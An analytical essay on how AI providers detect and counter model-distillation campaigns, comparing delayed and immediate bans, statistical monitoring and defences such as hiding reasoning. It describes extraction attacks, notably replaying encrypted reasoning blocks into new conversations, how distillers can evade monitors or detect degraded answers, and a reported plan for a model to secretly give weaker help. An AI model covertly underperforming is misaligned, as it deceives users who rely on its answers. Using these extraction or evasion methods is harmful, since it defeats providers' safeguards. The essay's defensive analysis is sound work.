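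DeKoven and colleagues conclude that deferred responses are the better long-term strategy because they reveal less to abusers and let the defender use an expensive detector for longer. But visible blocking also had some success. After a few months, Hublaagram could no longer deliver its likes reliably and listed all its products as "out of stock". Enforcement that leads abusers to adapt quickly can still ruin their business if adapting is expensive enough.

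### From removed follows to banned accounts

The Instagram experiment is good evidence that visible blocks lead to quick adaptation. It is weaker evidence for delayed bans, because the researchers banned nobody, to spare customers who also used their accounts normally. A closed account is much easier to notice than a missing follow in an account that gains and loses them all the time. The experiment also tested only a one-day delay, so it can't show whether a week would have worked better.

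The services may also have had less reason to care about the removals than DeKoven and colleagues suggest. Customers of Boostgram, Instalex and Instazood want to gain followers, but don't necessarily want to keep following the strangers they targeted. The services offer to unfollow those strangers automatically, and unfollows made up about 17% of Boostgram's actions and 25% of those by Instalex and Instazood. When Instagram removed a follow after a day, it did some of this unfollowing for them, and the stranger might already have followed back. On the decoy accounts, 10% to 16% of follows led to a follow back.

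This can't explain everything, because Hublaagram also ignored the removals, even though its customers wanted the follows themselves. Still, an abuser may fail to react to a response either because it is well hidden or because it does little harm. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations for three of the four services.

The biggest difference from AI is that Instagram could reverse the abuser's gains, whereas an AI provider can't delete answers a distiller has already saved. On Instagram, blocking and delayed removal both brought follows down to the limit, but delayed removal took a day longer. An AI provider that waits a day lets the distiller collect another day's worth of answers, so it needs a larger benefit from secrecy to justify the wait.

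### Hiding a response without postponing it

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes a related strategy for defending the site against spam, fake accounts and stolen passwords. It divides the contest between abuser and defender into four phases. During Attack, the abuser works undetected. During Detect, the defender has noticed the attack but is still preparing a response. During Defense, the response works and the abuser has not yet noticed it. During Mutate, the abuser looks for a way around it. The defender wants Attack and Detect to be short, and Defense and Mutate to be long.

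Facebook lengthened Defense by hiding its responses. For example, a suspected phisher could still see the messages they had sent, but the intended victims could not, so an attacker who checked whether the messages had gone through would be misled. To lengthen Mutate, Facebook preferred signals that were hard to change, such as network addresses, over the wording of messages.

A delayed ban should also lengthen the Defense and Mutate phases, but it does so by lengthening Detect, the phase in which abuse continues. Stein and colleagues strongly opposed this in most cases. One phishing attack in the paper grew for about eight hours before the system detected it, because each stolen account helped the phishers steal more. They preferred a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They accepted that some responses can be delayed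 or batched, but said many have to happen as the user acts.

The paper is an account by the system's builders, and it doesn't compare hidden responses with visible ones on similar attacks. It does suggest an important alternative to waiting, which is to stop the harm at once and hide this from the attacker. Facebook could do this because the phisher and the victim were different people, and Facebook controlled what each of them saw. A distiller both sends the prompt and receives the answer, so they notice if the provider withholds it. This makes postponing the ban more attractive for an AI provider than it was for Facebook.

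Online games are the best-known precedent for ban waves. Valve, the company behind the Steam game store, has long delayed bans from its anti-cheat system, VAC. A cheat developer sells one program to many players and wants to know quickly when the game company can detect it. The developer would learn this from an immediate ban on the first player. If the company waits, more players install the program, and the developer ends up with many angry customers at once. A reseller of AI accounts could have the same problem if hundreds of buyers lost access on the same day.

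But honest players have to put up with cheaters until the ban wave comes, and the cheat's developer can start work on a new version as soon as it does. Game companies' use of waves shows that they consider the tradeoff worthwhile, but not how much longer a detection method lasts because of the delay.

### What AI providers have said about timing

In February 2026, Anthropic listed four responses to distillation: detection, sharing intelligence, stricter access controls, and measures to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. It did not mention delaying bans. Anthropic prefers to act against a whole proxy operation, which is a reason to batch bans, but the aim is to catch every account. Anthropic doesn't present this approach as a way to protect its detection signals.

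In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week and that the pace had risen considerably over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts together. It also says that one exposed account brings down everything connected to it, but the article is sensational in tone and that claim may be the outlet's own interpretation.

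Banning a network together matches the last step of the procedure described above, but it doesn't show that the company waited first. A company that bans 20,000 accounts in a week may be banning about 3,000 a day as it finds them. The idea that AI companies delay bans to protect their signals is therefore an inference from what they would gain and from what other online services do.

### OpenAI's July campaign

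The most detailed public timeline is of a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, puts the earliest activity in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into writing out reasoning that the company normally withholds, without breaking its encryption. In one method, they copied an encrypted block of reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to decrypt it.

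The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives more precise dates. The activity began on July 1 at low volume. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a particular extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted the cluster by July 28.

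There were fewer than four requests per user on the two busiest days, so few of the accounts would have stood out by volume. OpenAI apparently started from the shared pattern and found more accounts from there, until the group was almost four times as large. This resembles detecting some accounts, mapping the rest and then acting on them all. But it took at most four days from the end of the low-volume period, and the investigation alone could easily have taken that long.

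The 91 days between the campaign's first activity and its disclosure overstate how long OpenAI took to act. OpenAI disrupted the campaign after 27 days and disclosed it 64 days later. Of those first 27 days, 23 came before the surge, when there was much less to notice. The most useful date would be when OpenAI first flagged one of the accounts, but it has not disclosed this. The "earliest observed activity" may also have been found later, since a company can trace the start of a campaign by searching old logs.

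OpenAI had other reasons to publish late. Describing the campaign in July might have shown others how to exploit weaknesses that it or its competitors had not yet fixed. Independent researchers had reported related weaknesses to OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated August 10, reports that the attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the problem. OpenAI also had to work with outside providers, because some of the campaign's traffic came through their services.

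Attribution may have taken time as well. OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. A provider can ban an account without knowing who is behind it, but it would want to be reasonably sure before publicly naming a competitor.

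Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also fixed the weakness that let someone who held another user's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover the contents. After such a fix, the provider has less reason to hide how it found the accounts, because an operator who learns the detection rule can't go back to the old method. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which followed in November, reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures come from internal tests with automated attackers. If they hold up in practice, this kind of distiller would gain much less from an open account, and both an early ban and a late one would do the provider less harm.

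### Bans within two hours

Anthropic evidently doesn't delay every ban. Clubic reports that, in a statement on October 12, Anthropic claimed to have banned tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

The two-hour figure describes the fastest cases, and without a median or a distribution, outsiders cannot tell how common those cases were. It is also unclear what counts as the start of a campaign. An operator may have prepared the accounts weeks earlier, and Anthropic may have linked them to a known network before their first suspicious request. In that case, the two hours would be how long Anthropic waited for proof.

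A provider might well ban quickly when the abuser can't drop the signal, such as attempts to extract reasoning, and slowly when the case depends on a link that the abuser could easily remove. The published timelines are consistent with this, but also with a policy of banning everyone as soon as the evidence is good enough.

The MiniMax campaign is similarly ambiguous evidence of delayed bans. Anthropic said that detecting it while it was still active gave "unprecedented visibility into the life cycle of distillation attacks", so the company evidently watched it for some time. But Anthropic may have been banning accounts throughout. Investigators could have followed the campaign by recognising the replacement accounts, without deliberately leaving any account open.

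A sudden wave of bans wouldn't show that a provider had waited. A better detector may find thousands of accounts that have broken the rules for months, and the provider may ban them all the same day. To the accounts' operators, this would look the same as a batch of delayed bans. Only the provider's records of when each account was first flagged and when it was banned could distinguish the two.

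## How long a provider can afford to wait

A provider may wait twice between first flagging an account and banning it. It first gathers evidence until it is sure enough to act, which protects honest customers from wrongful bans. It may then delay the ban further to hide the signal it used to detect the account. During this second wait, the provider already believes the account is abusive, so it knowingly allows more abuse to keep the signal secret.

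The two reasons for waiting can overlap, since time spent gathering evidence also helps to hide the signal. A provider should still know which reason it has, because it can use statistics to tell when the evidence is strong enough, but must rely largely on guesses about the attacker to judge the value of secrecy.

### Waiting for evidence

Suppose a provider checks a group of accounts once a week. Its detector raises an alarm in 10% of ordinary weeks and in 50% of weeks with a campaign. One alarm is weak evidence, so the provider uses a sequential test, which adds up the evidence each week and stops once there is enough to decide.

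The test uses a score that starts at 1. Each week, the provider multiplies it by how much more likely that week's result would be with a campaign than without one. An alarm is five times as likely with a campaign, so it multiplies the score by 5. A quiet week has a 50% chance with a campaign and a 90% chance without one, so it multiplies the score by about 0.56. The provider acts when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever acting when there is no campaign. If α is 1%, the score must reach 100. Alarms in each of the first three weeks are enough, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

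With ordinary traffic, the score behaves like money staked on fair bets, because its average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56, or about 1. Someone who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. This is an example of Ville's inequality. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, identifies the inequality as the guarantee behind alarms that stay valid however often someone checks them. An ordinary confidence interval, by contrast, is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

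During a campaign, the score tends to grow. Khilar uses a 1945 result by the statistician Abraham Wald to estimate how many weeks the best test of this kind needs on average:

$$
\text{weeks}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D},\qquad D=\sum_x P_1(x)\,\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}
$$

P₁(x) is the probability of a weekly result x during a campaign, and P₀(x) is its probability without one. D measures how different the two kinds of week are, and equals the average weekly growth in the logarithm of the score during a campaign. In the example, D is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56, or about 0.51. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the expected wait is 4.6 / 0.51, or about nine weeks.

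The table shows the same calculation for campaigns that are easier or harder to recognise. The detector still raises an alarm in 10% of ordinary weeks.

| Alarms in weeks with a campaign | D | Expected wait, α = 1% | Expected wait, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.76 | 2.6 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| 50% | 0.51 | 9 weeks | 13.5 weeks |
| 30% | 0.15 | 30 weeks | 45 weeks |

Cutting the acceptable chance of a false alarm to a tenth of its previous value lengthens the wait by only 50%. The wait grows much more when an attacker imitates ordinary traffic better, and it more than triples if the alarm rate during a campaign falls from 50% to 30%. Khilar points out that as long as some difference from ordinary traffic remains, imitation delays detection but doesn't prevent it. Still, a provider that needs 30 weeks to detect a campaign has in practice failed to stop it.

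The formula is an approximation. It assumes that weekly results are independent, that the campaign behaves the same way throughout, and that the provider knows both alarm rates. It also leaves out how far the score overshoots the threshold.

The wait is shorter if the provider already knows which accounts to watch. Khilar considers an ideal monitor that knows which accounts belong to a group sending 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks. About 1.48% of ordinary prompts in the data were about maths, so the group could send around 290 maths prompts over that period without looking unusual, but only about 51 more before the monitor would be expected to notice. The number of extra prompts it can hide grows with the square root of traffic, so a group sending four times as many prompts could hide only twice as many extra ones. No real monitor is this good, but the result suggests that linking accounts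 through payment or network data can save a lot of time later.

### What the attacker has gained by then

Khilar also measured how much an attacker learns before a provider catches them, under two alarm rules. Under the first rule, the provider acts the first time a week's score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of ordinary weeks should exceed. Each week has its own chance of a false alarm, so false alarms accumulate. In the later weeks of data, a quarter of the 16-week runs without a campaign set off at least one alarm, which is about what the simplest monitor's weekly false-alarm rate of 1.8% would produce.

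The second rule, called anytime-valid, keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. It uses a running score like the one above. A real provider doesn't know the exact probabilities, so the score depends on how extreme each week looks compared with past weeks. With the 320 past windows that Khilar used, even the most extreme week can multiply the score by only about 9.4. Two such weeks bring it to about 88, just short of the 100 needed for an alarm, so even an obvious campaign takes three weeks to catch.

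To measure the attacker's gain, Khilar trained SmolLM2-360M on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected. This language model has 360 million parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Before this training, it solved 3.5% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The campaign sent 1,640 prompts a week.

The first weekly alarm came in week 1, when the attacker's model had gained 8.8 percentage points on the benchmark. Under the anytime-valid rule, the alarm came in week 3, when the gain was 12.7 points. Waiting for stronger evidence therefore allowed the model to gain another 3.9 points. The model gained more in the first week than in the next two combined because each additional example helped less. It gained 7.5 points from 1,000 prompts and 15.9 from 10,000.

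When half of the campaign's prompts were ordinary, the simplest monitor took longer to catch it. In the development weeks, the first weekly alarm came in week 3, after the attacker had gained 9.5 points, and the anytime-valid alarm came in week 15, after a gain of 15.5. In the later weeks, neither rule caught the campaign within 16 weeks. Khilar's improved monitor, hollowed selection, raised a weekly alarm in the first week, when the attacker had gained 5.6 points. Khilar did not test hollowed selection with the anytime-valid rule and calls that result the most important number missing from the study.

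These results come from one small model and one benchmark, with two training runs for each campaign and answers taken from existing datasets. A difference of 3.9 points is only about 16 of the 400 test problems. A student model that already has most of the skill may also need far less data. One such model, with about 500 million parameters, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and no more from 900, apparently because it only had to learn the format of the answers. At 1,640 prompts a week, a campaign to train that model would have got all it needed in about ten hours. Real campaigns are also much bigger. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent as many exchanges in under a minute as Khilar's did in a week. The experiment is therefore better evidence that early answers can matter most than of how many weeks a provider can wait.

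A provider might use the weekly rule to decide which accounts a person should review, and the anytime-valid rule for decisions that are harder to reverse. The choice can greatly affect the number of false alarms, as research on monitoring other AI systems shows. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to detect changes in systems where one language model grades another. A common test that repeatedly checks the most recent results raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An anytime-valid test did so on 3%.

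But the guarantee holds only if ordinary data behaves as the test assumes. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through a related kind of detector, which raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper adds that none of the methods it discusses limits the consequences of responding to a false alarm. A provider therefore needs to check the false-alarm rate on its own traffic and have a way to reverse mistaken bans.

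### Waiting to hide the signal

Once the evidence is strong enough, the provider has to decide whether secrecy is worth a further delay. A simple model can show the tradeoff, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any provider.

Suppose an attacker needs three days to rebuild after each ban. If the old signal still works, the provider detects the new accounts after two days. If the attacker has identified the signal and removed it, detection takes 30 days. An immediate ban has a 50% chance of revealing the signal, which falls to 10% if the provider waits seven days and 5% if it waits 14.

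The attacker is active from the end of rebuilding until the next ban, so the share of time they are active is:

$$
\text{active share}=\frac{T+W}{R+T+W},\qquad T=(1-p)S+pL
$$

Here R is the rebuilding time, W is the deliberate delay, and p is the chance of losing the signal. Detection takes S days if the signal survives and L days if it doesn't, and T is the average of the two, weighted by p. With immediate bans, T is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 16 days. The attacker is active for 16 days out of every 19, or 84% of the time. With a seven-day delay, T falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 days. Adding the delay gives 11.8 active days out of every 14.8, or 80%.

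| Delay before the ban | Chance of losing the signal | Attacker active if a lost signal means 30 days to detection | Attacker active if it means 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 84% | 54% |
| 7 days | 10% | 80% | 76% |
| 14 days | 5% | 85% | 84% |

The seven-day delay is best, by a small margin, if losing the signal makes the attacker much harder to detect. It then prevents about 16 days of abuse over a year compared with immediate bans. Immediate bans are much better if the provider can detect the attacker within five days without the old signal.

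The rebuilding time is the same in every row, so the comparison reduces to a simple rule. Waiting W days is better than banning immediately if

$$
W<(p_0-p_W)(L-S)
$$

where p₀ and p_W are the chances of losing the signal with no delay and with a delay of W days. The right-hand side is the detection time that the delay saves on average. A seven-day delay saves 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 days, so it is worthwhile. A 14-day delay saves 12.6 days, which is less than it costs. With these probabilities, a week's delay makes sense only if detection without the signal would take more than 19.5 days. A provider with several independent ways of recognising the same operator probably has little reason to wait.

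### What the model leaves out

The signal may stop working while the provider waits. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied a similar problem for governments that hold secret software flaws for use in attacks. Using a flaw now may prevent the government from using it later, but the target may also fix it while the government waits. In their model, "stealth" is the chance that a flaw remains usable after it is used, and "persistence" is the chance that it remains usable if the government holds it back, according to Help Net Security's *Equation determines the optimal moment for a cyber attack*.

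The delay model includes only the first risk. Suppose there is also a 3% chance each day of the delay that the attacker changes the telltale feature for an unrelated reason, such as a software update. The signal then has only about an 81% chance of lasting the week. With both this risk and the risk from the ban included, the attacker is active about 85% of the time under a seven-day delay, slightly more than with immediate bans, so even a fairly small risk of losing the signal early can cancel the benefit of waiting.

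The three-day rebuilding time may also be too long. An attacker with replacement accounts ready, as Alibaba's operator had, stays active nearly all the time however quickly the provider bans each account, so the provider might do better to wait until it can close them all together. The model doesn't count this benefit of waiting to map the network. It also leaves out other operators who might learn from the same ban, which is another reason to protect a signal that catches many campaigns.

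In the model, however, the contest goes on indefinitely. A distiller who needs only one more week of answers may leave once they have them, and the preserved signal would then be useless against that campaign. Delay almost certainly does harm right away, and it helps only if the attacker later returns with the same habits.

The evidence is weakest on the chance of losing the signal. Even the Instagram experiment didn't measure how often a ban exposes a signal. A provider could estimate the chance from its own records by checking how often a signal kept working after bans at different delays. It would have to compare similar cases, because it probably delays bans more often for its most fragile signals.

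### How the kind of harm changes the answer

The model treats every active day as equally harmful. If that is true, the amount of harm per day doesn't affect which delay is best. The best delay is the same for an attacker who costs the provider $100 a day and one who costs $10,000 a day, as long as the other numbers match. It depends on how the harm is spread over time and how hard it would be to detect the attacker again.

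Distillation best fits the case for waiting, because its harm accumulates gradually. Another week at Alibaba's peak rate would have added about 21 million exchanges, or 14% of the 151 million that Anthropic counted. But when a campaign is only a week old, another week of access could double the attacker's collection, and Khilar's results suggest that early answers may be the most useful. Waiting also does more harm when the provider is about to release a new model, because a known distiller may redirect much of its traffic to the new model within a day, as MiniMax did.

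Payment fraud costs money every day. If 300 accounts on stolen cards each use $20 of computing a day, a week's delay costs $42,000, and the cardholders may face the charges first. The provider may also lose little by acting, because banks will report the next stolen cards too. As in the case where detection takes five days without the old signal, immediate action is clearly better. Free-credit fraud is slightly different because the credit limits the loss. An account with $4 left can cost the provider only $4 more in credit, so a short delay may be reasonable if it exposes hundreds of related accounts.

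When an account resells access, the provider often doesn't know what it would be allowing by waiting, because the requests depend on who the reseller's customers are. A delay that seems low-risk based on last week's traffic may seem much riskier when the reseller gets a new customer.

Even one dangerous answer may cause unacceptable harm. Under the model, a delay could still be the better choice, because reducing the attacker's total active time should also reduce the expected number of dangerous requests. But the delay's advantage of four percentage points in the example depends on guessed probabilities, whereas the provider already knows that the account is dangerous. Severe harm can also occur before any useful delay would end, as in the three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems that Anthropic described.

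### Knowingly letting an intruder continue

Security teams face the same choice when they find an intruder in their network. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, lists acting too early as a common mistake, because the intruder may notice and change tactics. Blocking the intruder's servers too soon can also stop defenders from seeing what the intruder is doing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2020) version of the same five-nation advisory recommends first collecting logs and other evidence, then taking steps that won't tip off the intruder.

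Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts more weight on the danger of waiting. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* warned that if containment was delayed, an intruder could gain more access or break into other systems. It also warned that an organisation that knowingly let an intrusion continue might be liable if the intruder used the organisation's computers to attack someone else. The guide allowed defenders to watch an intruder only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the intruder can do little damage.

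In April 2025, NIST replaced that guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new guide keeps the warning that intentional delay can be dangerous and tells teams to discuss the plan with their legal department first. Its passage on delay no longer mentions liability or forbids other kinds of monitoring. Elsewhere, it advises teams to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate further, and to set the speed of a response by factors such as likely impact and urgency.

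Waiting is sometimes safer for an AI provider than for a company with an intruder in its network. The intruder can steal data or destroy systems that the company depends on, while a distiller mostly takes more of what it has already taken. But the provider has no easy equivalent of a sandbox, because the abuser receives real answers from the model, and altering those answers would cause other problems.

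It isn't clear whether the 2012 warning about liability would apply to an AI provider whose customer used the model to attack someone. Either way, the provider's records would show when it flagged the account and that it chose to leave it open. Protecting a detection rule would be a poor justification to give a victim unless the provider could show that it had considered and limited the risk to others. This is a good reason to involve lawyers before the first such case, and to record who approved each delay and when it must end.

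### Blocking the request now and the account later

A provider can often avoid choosing between safety and secrecy by blocking the dangerous request at once but leaving the account open while it investigates. The attacker learns that a filter stopped the request, which they could have learned from any account, but not that the provider has linked this account to 300 others.

NIST's guidance allows for this. The 2012 guide advised a separate strategy for each major type of incident and recognised partial as well as full containment. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting software contain some threats automatically and letting staff choose further measures. An AI provider could use a filter to automatically refuse requests for dangerous biology, and have an investigator decide when to close the network.

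The block has to look the same as it would for any other customer, or an operator could work out which accounts are flagged by sending the same borderline request from several accounts. A split response protects people only from requests that the filter recognises. An attacker who breaks a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces could continue during the delay, so the provider should close the account immediately if its record shows a serious threat that the filter can't reliably stop.

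When an API key is stolen, the provider can immediately disable it and warn the company that owns it, while continuing to look for other accounts that the thief uses. Leaving the key active would expose the owner to more charges and other organisations to more attacks. The thief will notice that the key has stopped working, but may not realise that the provider detected the theft, because keys stop working for many reasons, including the owner replacing them.

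Splitting the response helps least with ordinary distillation, because there may be no single request worth blocking. The provider can still decide in advance what would end the delay early. For example, a provider that plans to ban a network in seven days could act sooner if traffic doubles, if an account asks for help with an intrusion, or if the telltale template starts to disappear from new requests. In the last case, the operator may already be removing the signal, so waiting would do little to protect it.

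## Responses short of a ban

A provider that leaves a suspicious account open can still make it less useful. The provider can slow the account down, ask who owns it, hide part of each answer, or charge for requests that it blocks. Some measures apply to every customer, so they don't show which accounts the provider suspects. Others apply only to flagged accounts, and an operator who notices them may learn almost as much as from a ban.

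| Response | What it does | What an attacker can observe | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps the number of requests in a given time | The cap, after a few tests | Busy customers have to wait |
| Identity check | Ties the account to a person or company | The demand for documents, and which ones pass | Delay, less privacy, and exclusion of people without the right documents |
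| Weaker model | Sends requests to a less capable model | Lower test scores | They may pay for a model they don't get |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Removes the working that distillers want | The missing text, which is missing for everyone | Answers are harder to check |
| Altered answers | Makes answers less useful for training | Possibly nothing, possibly lower test scores | Worse answers, with no warning |
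| Planted false data | Adds errors that can later identify a copied model | Claims that fail a fact check | They may rely on a false claim |
| Charge for blocked requests | Bills for a request that gets no answer | The charge | They pay for the provider's mistakes |

### Rate limits and identity checks

A rate limit that applies only to flagged accounts reveals to the operator that the provider has noticed something. A limit on all new accounts avoids this, but an operator can get around it by opening more accounts. It would also hold back an honest start-up whose product suddenly became popular, unless the provider quickly raised the limit for customers with a good payment record.

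Identity checks make each account more expensive. Suppose a check raises the price of a fraudulent account from $2 to $50. If the account sends 30,000 requests before the provider bans it, the extra cost is only 0.16 cents per request. If the ban comes after 100 requests, it is 48 cents. Leaving detected accounts open for a long time therefore makes identity checks much less effective.

Asking only suspicious customers for documents tells them they have been flagged. A provider can instead ask everyone who reaches a set spending level, or require approval for particular capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) mentions one example of required approval, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives only approved organisations full access to its models' computer-security capabilities. A reseller can still get around such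 checks by paying someone with genuine documents to register and then sharing the account.

### Hiding the reasoning from everyone

A provider can hide its model's reasoning traces, since these are what distillers most want. OpenAI's API doesn't expose them by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. According to Interconnects, fear of distillation was the likely cause of Google's change. The change also affected researchers, because some prominent early work on reasoning had used Gemini's traces.

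A summary of the model's reasoning can show a customer which approach the model took while leaving out most of the steps that a student model would learn from. But a programmer who wants to know why the model deleted a line of code may need one of the omitted steps.

Hiding the reasoning from every customer doesn't reveal which accounts the provider has flagged, but it gives distillers a reason to look for the hidden text elsewhere. Anthropic's API still gives customers an encrypted copy, and if someone can get the model to reveal its contents, hiding the original achieves little.

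### Anthropic's October 2026 measures

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic described defences meant mainly to protect this hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides them into controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and penalties for persistent abusers. The penalties are bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

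The API also restricts moving encrypted blocks between conversations. When a customer's software sends a block back, the API checks that it matches the model in use and the messages before it. If a distiller copies a block into a new conversation and asks Claude to write it out, the second check fails because those messages are different.

For affected accounts, the API now returns an error if anything before a reasoning block has changed, according to Anthropic's help page. Some legitimate software also triggers this error, because developers often shorten a long conversation by deleting or rewriting earlier messages, or change the list of tools the model can use. Developers can choose to drop the block instead, which lets the request go through, but Claude then no longer sees its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, this also removes every later reasoning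 block in the conversation. The API lists the blocks it dropped and doesn't charge for them.

The error message names the first block that failed. That detail would help someone probing for a hidden request limit, but here it reveals very little, because the rule is already in the documentation and the only way to satisfy it is to return the conversation unchanged. This makes the check one of the few defences that come close to Kerckhoffs's principle. On Claude Fable 5.1, however, the API enforces the check for new accounts, so operators with older accounts may be able to avoid it for now.

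The classifier handles requests meant to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. In a typical two-stage design, a fast program examines every request and sends the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate program. If the first program flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly blocks 2% of those, the two together block only 0.1% of honest requests. The provider can therefore use the more accurate program without running it on all its traffic. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic's claim that its system is "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons".

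Charging for blocked requests makes repeated extraction attempts more expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since September 24, Anthropic has billed for some blocked requests even when Claude produced no answer. Suppose a request costs two cents and one extraction attempt in 500 succeeds, which is about the success rate OpenAI reported in internal tests of its newest safeguards. Each stolen trace then costs two cents if blocked requests are free, but $10 if the provider bills for all of them.

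That calculation assumes the attacker pays the bill, but some operators use stolen cards or free credit. If the attacker uses a stolen API key, the company that owns it may have to pay for the blocked requests. Legitimate customers also pay for requests the classifier blocks by mistake. Most of them probably lose little money, and the failed request may bother them more. Still, a provider that earns money from its own errors has less reason to fix them, so it should refund wrongly blocked requests.

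Anthropic estimates the resulting fall in harvested data at around 90 to 99%. A campaign that extracted a million traces a day would still get 100,000 after a 90% cut, but only 10,000 after a 99% cut.

Clubic notes that the evidence comes from internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers found a method that its detectors miss, the measured total would fall even though the theft continued. The figure also covers only reasoning, while distillers can still collect Claude's final answers.

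Even if the figure is right, cutting the data by 90% may reduce the benefit to the student model by much less than 90%. In Khilar's experiment with a small model, a tenth of the data still gave nearly half the benefit. A frontier laboratory starts from a much stronger model and collects far more data, so the proportion could be quite different.

Clubic reports that Anthropic gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight these campaigns, and that the measures forced several developers to modify their software. Giving up that much revenue suggests that Anthropic takes the threat seriously, but it doesn't show how well the defences work.

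### Altering answers in secret

The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026 makes a more controversial recommendation, that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are worth less. It also asks the companies to improve detection and share information with one another, and to do all three immediately. The advisory names six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu) and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

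Parts of the advisory need caution. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The recommendation to alter responses doesn't depend on this detail.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 method by Savani and colleagues for steering a model towards wording that makes a student model trained on it perform worse. An older method by Kariyappa and Qureshi gives correct predictions for ordinary inputs and wrong ones for inputs unlike those the model normally handles. It could give wrong answers to specialised customers, such as a firm that checks insurance claims,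 because their business is unusual.

Secretly altering a model's answers is harder for a distiller to detect than a ban. The account stays open, and because answers vary anyway, one poor answer doesn't prove that the provider is altering them. Alteration could also reduce the harm from delaying a ban, since the distiller would collect less useful data while investigators map the rest of the network.

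But the advisory also reports that distillers have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. A simple version would be a set of questions with known answers, which the distiller mixes into its requests. The number of test questions needed to notice a drop in quality is roughly

$$
n\approx\frac{9\,p(1-p)}{d^2}
$$

where p is the share of questions the model normally gets right and d is the drop. The 9 makes the drop three times as large as the typical random variation in the score. If the model normally gets 84% right and the provider lowers this to 74%, about 120 questions are enough. A drop of only two points takes about 3,000. For a campaign sending 3 million requests a day, even 3,000 is just a tenth of one percent of its traffic.

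The distiller, whom altered answers are meant to deceive, has the means to detect them, but an honest customer flagged by mistake usually doesn't. A small firm that uses the model to summarise contracts probably has no set of test questions and no second account to compare, so it will blame its own prompts or decide that the model isn't very good. This seems to me a decisive objection to altering answers on weak evidence.

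A wrongly banned customer knows about the ban and can complain, but someone who gets altered answers may act on them before realizing that anything is wrong. Altered answers can also harm people other than the account holder, because a proxy network passes them on to its own customers. If the provider weakens code that it believes is going to a distiller, some of that code may end up in a real product.

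A similar practice caused an outcry when Anthropic planned to have Claude Fable 5 secretly give less effective help. That measure targeted requests on certain subjects rather than suspected distillation campaigns, but the complaint applies equally to both. Customers who know that a provider sometimes gives poor answers on purpose can't assume a poor answer is an honest mistake.

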